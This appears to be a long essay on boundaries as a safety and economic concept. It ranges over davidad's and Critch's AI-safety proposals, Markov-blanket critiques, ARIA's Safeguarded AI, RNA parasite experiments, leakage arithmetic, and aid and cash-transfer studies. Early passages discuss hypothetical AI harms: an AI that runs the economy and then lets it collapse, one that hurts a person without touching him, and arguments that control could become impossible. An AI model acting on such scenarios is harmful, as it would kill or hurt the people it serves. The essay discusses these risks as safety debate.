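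A commenter on Lakin's post tested the idea with a list of awkward cases, and davidad answered them. He explained that an action pierces a person's boundary if it makes a simplified model of them, in which the world reaches them only through the usual channels, less accurate at predicting what happens. Sealing someone's house in concrete probably counts, because people can normally walk out of their homes, but withholding a cure doesn't. Destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely doesn't count either, so he would also give an AI a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water. He called advertising a weak point of the concept, since the persuasion people already live with is "pretty bad" and yet entirely normal.

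He differs most sharply from Taylor on the case of the food sources. A feedback loop that gets no inputs stops, however good its boundary is. Another commenter, replying to Lakin's compilation, imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI never breaks into anyone's body or home. In Taylor's terms from 2017, humanity would have turned from an island into a moon base. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be so, but people would then be protected only if they had obtained such a promise.

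Some critics doubt that any definition of boundaries can keep people safe from an AI. One argued that a precise membrane will either leave easy ways to torture someone without piercing it or cover so much that everyone pierces everyone else's all the time. Another described how to hurt a man called Steve without touching him, by creating minds he would care about, making them suffer, and never telling him. Programmers could rule out that method, but a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find others. As a third commenter noted, these arguments don't prove that a definition is impossible. They suggest that boundaries work better as one safeguard among several than as the only one.

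### Trouble with the blanket

The mathematics also has problems, the first being that a Markov blanket is fixed while agents can move. Abram Demski's *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) presents this argument, which comes from Sam Eisenstat, and Lakin's *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose each variable in a model describes a small region of space at a particular time, and the grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it sees. The blanket has to be the same set of regions whichever way the grasshopper hops. A set that covers both paths includes empty air, but a set that covers neither loses the grasshopper when it jumps.

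John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that a blanket can consist of any quantities that separate the inside from the outside, not just a set of places. For example, it could include the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever the grasshopper is. Demski accepted this and added a note that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption. But he pointed out that Critch needs to know the direction of causation to tell perceptions from actions, and quantities that move with an animal may not fit neatly into a causal model.

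Critch's measures also depend on which histories of the world one thinks likely. If the submarine only sails through calm, shallow water, the sea never gets in, and a weak hull scores as well as a strong one. The scores differ only if the model includes deep dives and storms, and somebody has to decide how many. Critch also uses a single clock for the whole world and says he is ignoring relativity. Davidad calls such a clock clearly inadequate and would prefer to record only which events can influence which others.

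Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so they don't have a stable Markov blanket. This objection weakens Taylor's argument less, because her argument requires skin to hold in heat but not to remain the same skin from month to month. A stable boundary also isn't enough for agency. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* observes that a rock has a clear boundary that outlasts those of living things. Critch's definition excludes the rock because it makes no decisions, and Taylor would say that it has a boundary but no generator.

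### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to test blankets on data. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) describes a program that looks for agents in unlabeled measurements from a simulated world. The program groups variables that carry information about each other, then checks whether each group has a boundary that screens off its inside from everything else, allowing for a small leak. If the check fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Zarncke tolerates leaks because an agent with a perfect boundary could neither learn nor cooperate.

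The program soon merges agents into one if they share resources. On Taylor's view this may be right, since she draws a boundary around a whole trust network for much the same reason, though it looks like an error if the aim is to count individuals. The program also counts separate solar panels as one agent if they all respond to sunlight in the same way. Taylor would presumably object, since a thief can steal one panel and leave the rest. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

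Davidad's plan has changed direction. He took it to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, where he started a program called Safeguarded AI with about £50 million. In an interview published in November 2025, he described abandoning the selection process for one part of the program and widening another into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance (ARIA, 2025). He has since become a technical adviser, and the program now concentrates on that toolkit and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts, such as software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such tools could check that an AI's plan does not cross a boundary, but only after someone has specified the boundary.

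To show how much thinking AI can already do alone, the same thesis cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. By Taylor's 2017 definition, though, such a model is still comparable to the moon base example. It runs on chips that people make and electricity that people supply, and it would stop without them.

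Some writers on self-sustaining AI think the main danger begins when that dependence ends and machines form a complete artificial ecosystem. They argue that a more intelligent AI is also more complex, and that the burden on whatever controls it grows faster than the controller's capacity. Control would then be impossible in the long run, even if people solved Taylor's philosophical problems. This conclusion depends on the burden growing faster than the capacity, which one proponent concedes still has to be argued for.

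## How much leakage growth can survive

Taylor gives no formula for how much leakage a loop can survive, but a simple one will do as an illustration. Suppose a stock of goods grows by a fraction g in each period and then loses a fraction l of the total. Each period multiplies the stock by

(1 + g)(1 − l)

The stock grows only if this number is greater than 1, which means that l has to be less than g/(1 + g). For example, if 100 machines become 110, the owner can lose 10 of the 110, or about 9.1 percent, and still have as many as before. For a stock that grows by 10 percent before losses, the formula gives these results:

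| Leakage per period | Net growth per period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Doubles in about 7 periods |
| 5% | 4.5% | Doubles in about 16 periods |
| 9.1% | 0% | Stays the same |
| 12% | −3.2% | Halves in about 21 periods |

Leakage of 5 percent is well below the limit, but it makes the stock take more than twice as long to double. So even if very few loops are shrinking, losses could help explain why the world isn't richer.

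Guards and locks also cost money. Suppose the owner of the stock that leaks 12 percent spends 3 points of growth on security, which lowers growth before losses from 10 to 7 percent and cuts leakage to 4 percent. The stock now grows by about 2.7 percent per period instead of shrinking. But if she spends another 3 points to cut leakage to 2 percent, net growth drops to 1.9 percent. Past a certain point she does better to tolerate some theft, so leakage has to be low enough for the stock to grow, but it doesn't have to be zero.

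### Growing without a barrier

Speed can sometimes replace protection. A stock that doubles every period can lose almost half of what it has and still grow, and one that multiplies fivefold can lose almost 80 percent. A dandelion scatters its seeds with little to protect them and loses nearly all of them, yet dandelions spread. (Each plant still has a skin, so speed makes up for the lack of one boundary, not of every boundary.)

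Abundance helps when the leak has a fixed size. Suppose a merchant's stock grows by 10 percent a week and a thief takes 5 crates a week, the most he can carry. If the merchant starts with 60 crates, he gains 6 and loses 5 in the first week, and his stock keeps growing. If he starts with 40, he gains only 4 that week, and he has nothing left after about 17 weeks. Oaks benefit similarly in years when they drop more acorns than the local animals can eat.

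Distance can also keep goods safe. Thieves may leave a remote farm alone because the trip would cost more than the stolen goods would be worth. This is an exception to Taylor's thesis only if distance isn't a boundary. If a boundary is anything that limits what crosses, distance counts as one, and the thesis still holds but is less informative. Speed and abundance are clearer exceptions, because goods leave freely and the stock grows anyway. Taylor says only that security problems "generally" require boundaries, so these cases limit her claim without refuting it.

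### Parasites in a test tube

Biologists have tested something close to Taylor's claim on molecules. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can carry genetic information and speed up chemical reactions. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) defends the theory that RNA did both at an early stage of life. Copying RNA creates a positive feedback loop, since each copy can serve as a template for more.

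Copying sometimes produces shorter strands that have lost the useful part of the sequence but that the enzyme can still copy. It usually copies them faster because they are short. Biologists call these strands parasites because they use up enzyme and raw materials without contributing anything to the loop.

Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, studied whether droplets could protect a useful RNA from parasites. The useful RNA cuts another molecule and makes it glow. The researchers supplied a viral enzyme that copied both the useful RNA and the parasites. They let about 1.5 million strands multiply for three hours, pooled the RNA, moved a small sample into fresh ingredients and started again, for up to nine rounds. In one version, the RNA mixed freely in a single tube. In another, it was divided among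 about a million water droplets, each 28 micrometers across and surrounded by oil. In a third, a machine also sorted the droplets after each round and kept only those that glowed brightly.

In the open tube, the useful RNA was gone by the fourth round. In droplets without sorting, it disappeared around the seventh. By the ninth round, fewer than 0.05 percent of the unsorted droplets that contained copied RNA still had any that worked, down from more than 87 percent in the first. With sorting, the figure was still above 86 percent after nine rounds. In a test that began with four parasites for every useful strand, sorting raised the useful RNA from 19 to 92 percent of the total in three rounds.

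Because parasites multiplied inside their droplets and the researchers then mixed the droplets' contents back together, the walls helped only when droplets full of parasites contributed less to the next round than the others did. The walls also worked better when each droplet held fewer strands. With about seven strands per droplet at the start of the ninth round, useful RNA ended up as 28 percent of the total, compared with 83 percent when most droplets started with one strand or none.

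In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (2016), Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues didn't need a sorting machine. Their useful RNA, the host, carries the instructions for the copying enzyme, so a parasite in a droplet without a host can't multiply. The host is about 2,000 units long and the parasite about 220. The researchers diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh ingredients every five hours for 19 rounds.

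With and without droplets, parasites appeared within ten hours and came to outnumber hosts by about 100 to 1. Then hosts and parasites both declined. In the open tube, the researchers eventually could no longer detect either, and neither reappeared in five more rounds. In the droplets, both began to recover after 45 hours, peaked at about 70 hours, and fell again, much as fox and rabbit populations can rise and fall together.

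The fivefold dilution amounts to leakage of 80 percent per round, so by the formula above the RNA had to multiply at least fivefold each round to keep up. The droplets helped the host multiply fast enough to survive this loss, though they didn't reduce it. They did this partly by separating hosts from parasites. At one point on the researchers' chart, parasites outnumber hosts 100 to 1, but there is only one parasite for every four droplets, so a host has a 78 percent chance of landing in a droplet without any. The droplets also kept the enzyme close to the RNA that had produced it. In an open tube with so few hosts, the enzyme would be too dilute to encounter much RNA to copy, while inside a droplet with a host it was at least 40 times as concentrated. This is close to Taylor's argument, since an enzyme that drifts away can't help make more of the RNA it came from.

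After another 24 rounds in droplets, the host had evolved a defense. When the researchers mixed this host with 100 times as much parasite, the two ended up in roughly equal amounts, whereas the parasite had swamped the original host. Most of the improvement came from changes to the enzyme, which now copied hosts but hardly any parasites. The new defense is more like Taylor's trust networks than like skin, because a parasite can be in the same droplet as the host and still hardly be copied.

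Some leakage may even be useful, because a perfectly sealed droplet would trap the parasites that arise inside it along with its host. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* notes that droplets have to get rid of these parasites, and that regular washing out and mixing is a simple way to do it.

But survival depends on how often the droplets are diluted and mixed. In one long experiment with transfers every five hours, the RNA diversified and was still multiplying steadily after more than 240 generations, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026). The same research group then put some of this RNA into a machine that diluted the droplets more often, and ran it for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations. Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution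 toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, report that the RNA lost its diversity and often died out in the later stages. They attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time for copying between dilutions, while AZoLifeSciences emphasizes that the machine also mixed the droplets' contents more often. The RNA was in droplets throughout, so droplets alone were not enough to prevent these losses.

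### Protection without a membrane

A compartment doesn't need a membrane. Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2020), in *Translation-coupled RNA replication and parasitic replicators in membrane-free compartments*, used droplets that form when a mixture separates into two liquids, both mostly water. The droplets concentrated the RNA and proteins, let in the small raw materials the loop needs, and kept parasites from multiplying. They still have an edge, so they fit Taylor's thesis easily.

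RNA on a surface is a harder case for Taylor. If strands spread slowly, useful ones stay near their relatives, and parasites mostly exhaust their own neighborhood. In the computer model in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016), RNA survived without compartments, and strong parasites indirectly helped it evolve to copy itself better. An observer could draw a boundary around each cluster of useful RNA, but distance protects the cluster, not a physical barrier.

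The protection depends on strands not moving too much. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* describes a model in which RNA on a mineral surface needs several different strands close together. Some mixing helps by bringing different kinds together, but intensive mixing lets parasites invade.

Compartments still seem to work better. *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells* (Shah, de Bouter and colleagues, 2019) compares models of the two arrangements, matched as closely as possible. In both, RNA survives only if it copies itself fast enough and with few enough errors, but survival is much easier in protocells, which are simple compartments that grow and divide. If the models are right, a boundary helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. None of this shows how life began, since the models simplify the chemistry and the laboratory systems use a copying enzyme from a virus that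 infects bacteria.

### Giving away a tenth

Effective altruists often recommend giving away 10 percent of one's income, which Taylor calls a negative feedback loop in *Boundaries enable positive material-informational feedback loops* because "the more you make, the more you give away". She thinks effective altruism, taken to its logical conclusion, would put great weight on building sustainable positive loops. But she objects to the movement's practice, and says she can't in good conscience let its ideology substantially control how most systems she creates allocate resources.

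Giving away a tenth of income slows growth but doesn't normally reverse it. Suppose a fund of $100,000 earns 10 percent a year, and its owner gives away a tenth of the earnings each year and reinvests the rest. She gives away $1,000 of the first year's $10,000, so the fund grows by 9 percent a year and doubles in about eight years instead of seven. The fund would shrink if she instead gave away a tenth of the whole fund every year, since 1.10 × 0.90 is 0.99.

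Over 50 years, the slower growth would leave the fund at 74 times its original size, compared with 117 times if she had given nothing. The pledge also takes a larger share of the money that low savers could invest. Someone who earns $50,000 and spends $45,000 has $5,000 left to invest, and giving a tenth of her income would take all of it unless she spent less. Taylor's description fits this person much better than it fits the owner of the fund.

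A gift leaks out of the donor's household but stays inside any boundary that contains both the donor and the recipients, and it may grow faster among the recipients. Taylor accepts that this could happen in theory, but she rarely believes effective altruists who claim it, because she takes a high poverty rate as a sign that negative loops such as corruption are likely stronger than the positive ones.

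### What poverty is evidence of

A commenter on the essay accepted that Taylor's explanation of poverty might be true, but suggested that a poor country may instead have mostly positive loops that have barely started. Growth often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches a limit. A country near the bottom of the curve may get more from an extra dollar than a rich country near the top.

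A country's level of wealth can't settle this, because a poor country may be growing quickly from a low base or losing what it has. The merchants show how both explanations could be partly right. The one with 40 crates is getting poorer because of a leak, as Taylor would expect, yet a single gift of 20 crates would start his stock growing even if nobody caught the thief. A gift of 5 crates would only delay his ruin by about seven weeks. So even where leaks cause poverty, giving can work if the gift is large enough and the leak doesn't grow with the stock.

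Some aid does leak. For the 22 countries most dependent on World Bank aid, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, compared the dates of World Bank payments with foreign bank deposits between 1990 and 2010. In quarters when a country received aid worth 1 percent of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens known for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, rose by 3.4 percent. Deposits in countries such as Germany and France didn't rise. Since haven deposits averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, the increase was worth about 0.075 percent of GDP, or 7.5 percent of the aid.

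The pattern partly supports Taylor. Leakage was about 15 percent in the seven most aid-dependent countries and about 4 percent in a wider group of 46, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The deposit data don't identify account owners, so the researchers can't prove that officials took the money, though they find other explanations less convincing. Their figures also exclude money that people spent on houses and luxuries or hid behind shell companies. But very large amounts of aid may encourage corruption, in which case the leakage is partly a result of the aid and is weaker evidence about why the country was poor to begin with.

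The 9.1 percent limit in the leakage model applies to a share of the whole stock that disappears every period, whereas the 7.5 percent that Andersen and colleagues measured is a share of each payment that disappears once, around the time it arrives. The two figures are therefore not comparable. If $7.50 of a $100 aid payment disappears on the way in, the remaining $92.50 can still start a loop that grows, or be wasted in some other way.

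Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied what happens to money after it enters a local economy. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive money, and they varied the share of villages chosen from area to area so they could detect effects on neighbors. At the program's peak, the gifts came to more than 15 percent of the treated villages' annual output.

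Much of the money stayed nearby. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. The researchers estimate that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months. The estimate is imprecise, and although they could rule out a negative effect with some confidence, they couldn't firmly rule out a gain of less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board.

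These results count against the idea that money given to a poor place soon leaves it. But a multiplier of 2.5 isn't the kind of growth Taylor has in mind. Egger and colleagues estimate that people spent about 76 cents of each dollar they received on things produced locally, and saved the rest or spent it on goods from elsewhere. If the shopkeeper who receives the 76 cents spends the same share locally, the next person gets 58 cents, the one after that 44, and so on, for a total of about $3.20. Each round is smaller than the last, so the effect of a single gift eventually fades.

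Lasting growth would require the villages to increase their capacity to produce, for instance by buying machines. The researchers found little sign of this. Businesses in the villages that received money took in 65 percent more revenue but hardly increased their investment, possibly because they had spare capacity. The typical shop or workshop had only its owner working there, and the average business outside farming saw about two customers an hour, so a miller who had been waiting for customers could serve more of them with the same mill. Households that received money acquired some things that might earn income, such as livestock and bicycles, but about half of the increase in their possessions was in things like beds and radios. The effect on spending was still detectable after two years, but that is too short a time to tell whether the commenter's young loops had started to grow on their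 own.

How the money is delivered also matters. GiveDirectly sent payments straight to people's phones, while World Bank aid often goes through governments. Egger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the economist Aart Kraay used lending by donors to estimate the effect of government spending in developing countries. He found that each dollar spent added less than a dollar to output. A corrupt ministry has little chance to divert money it never handles, so a country that is poor because of corruption can still be a good place to give.
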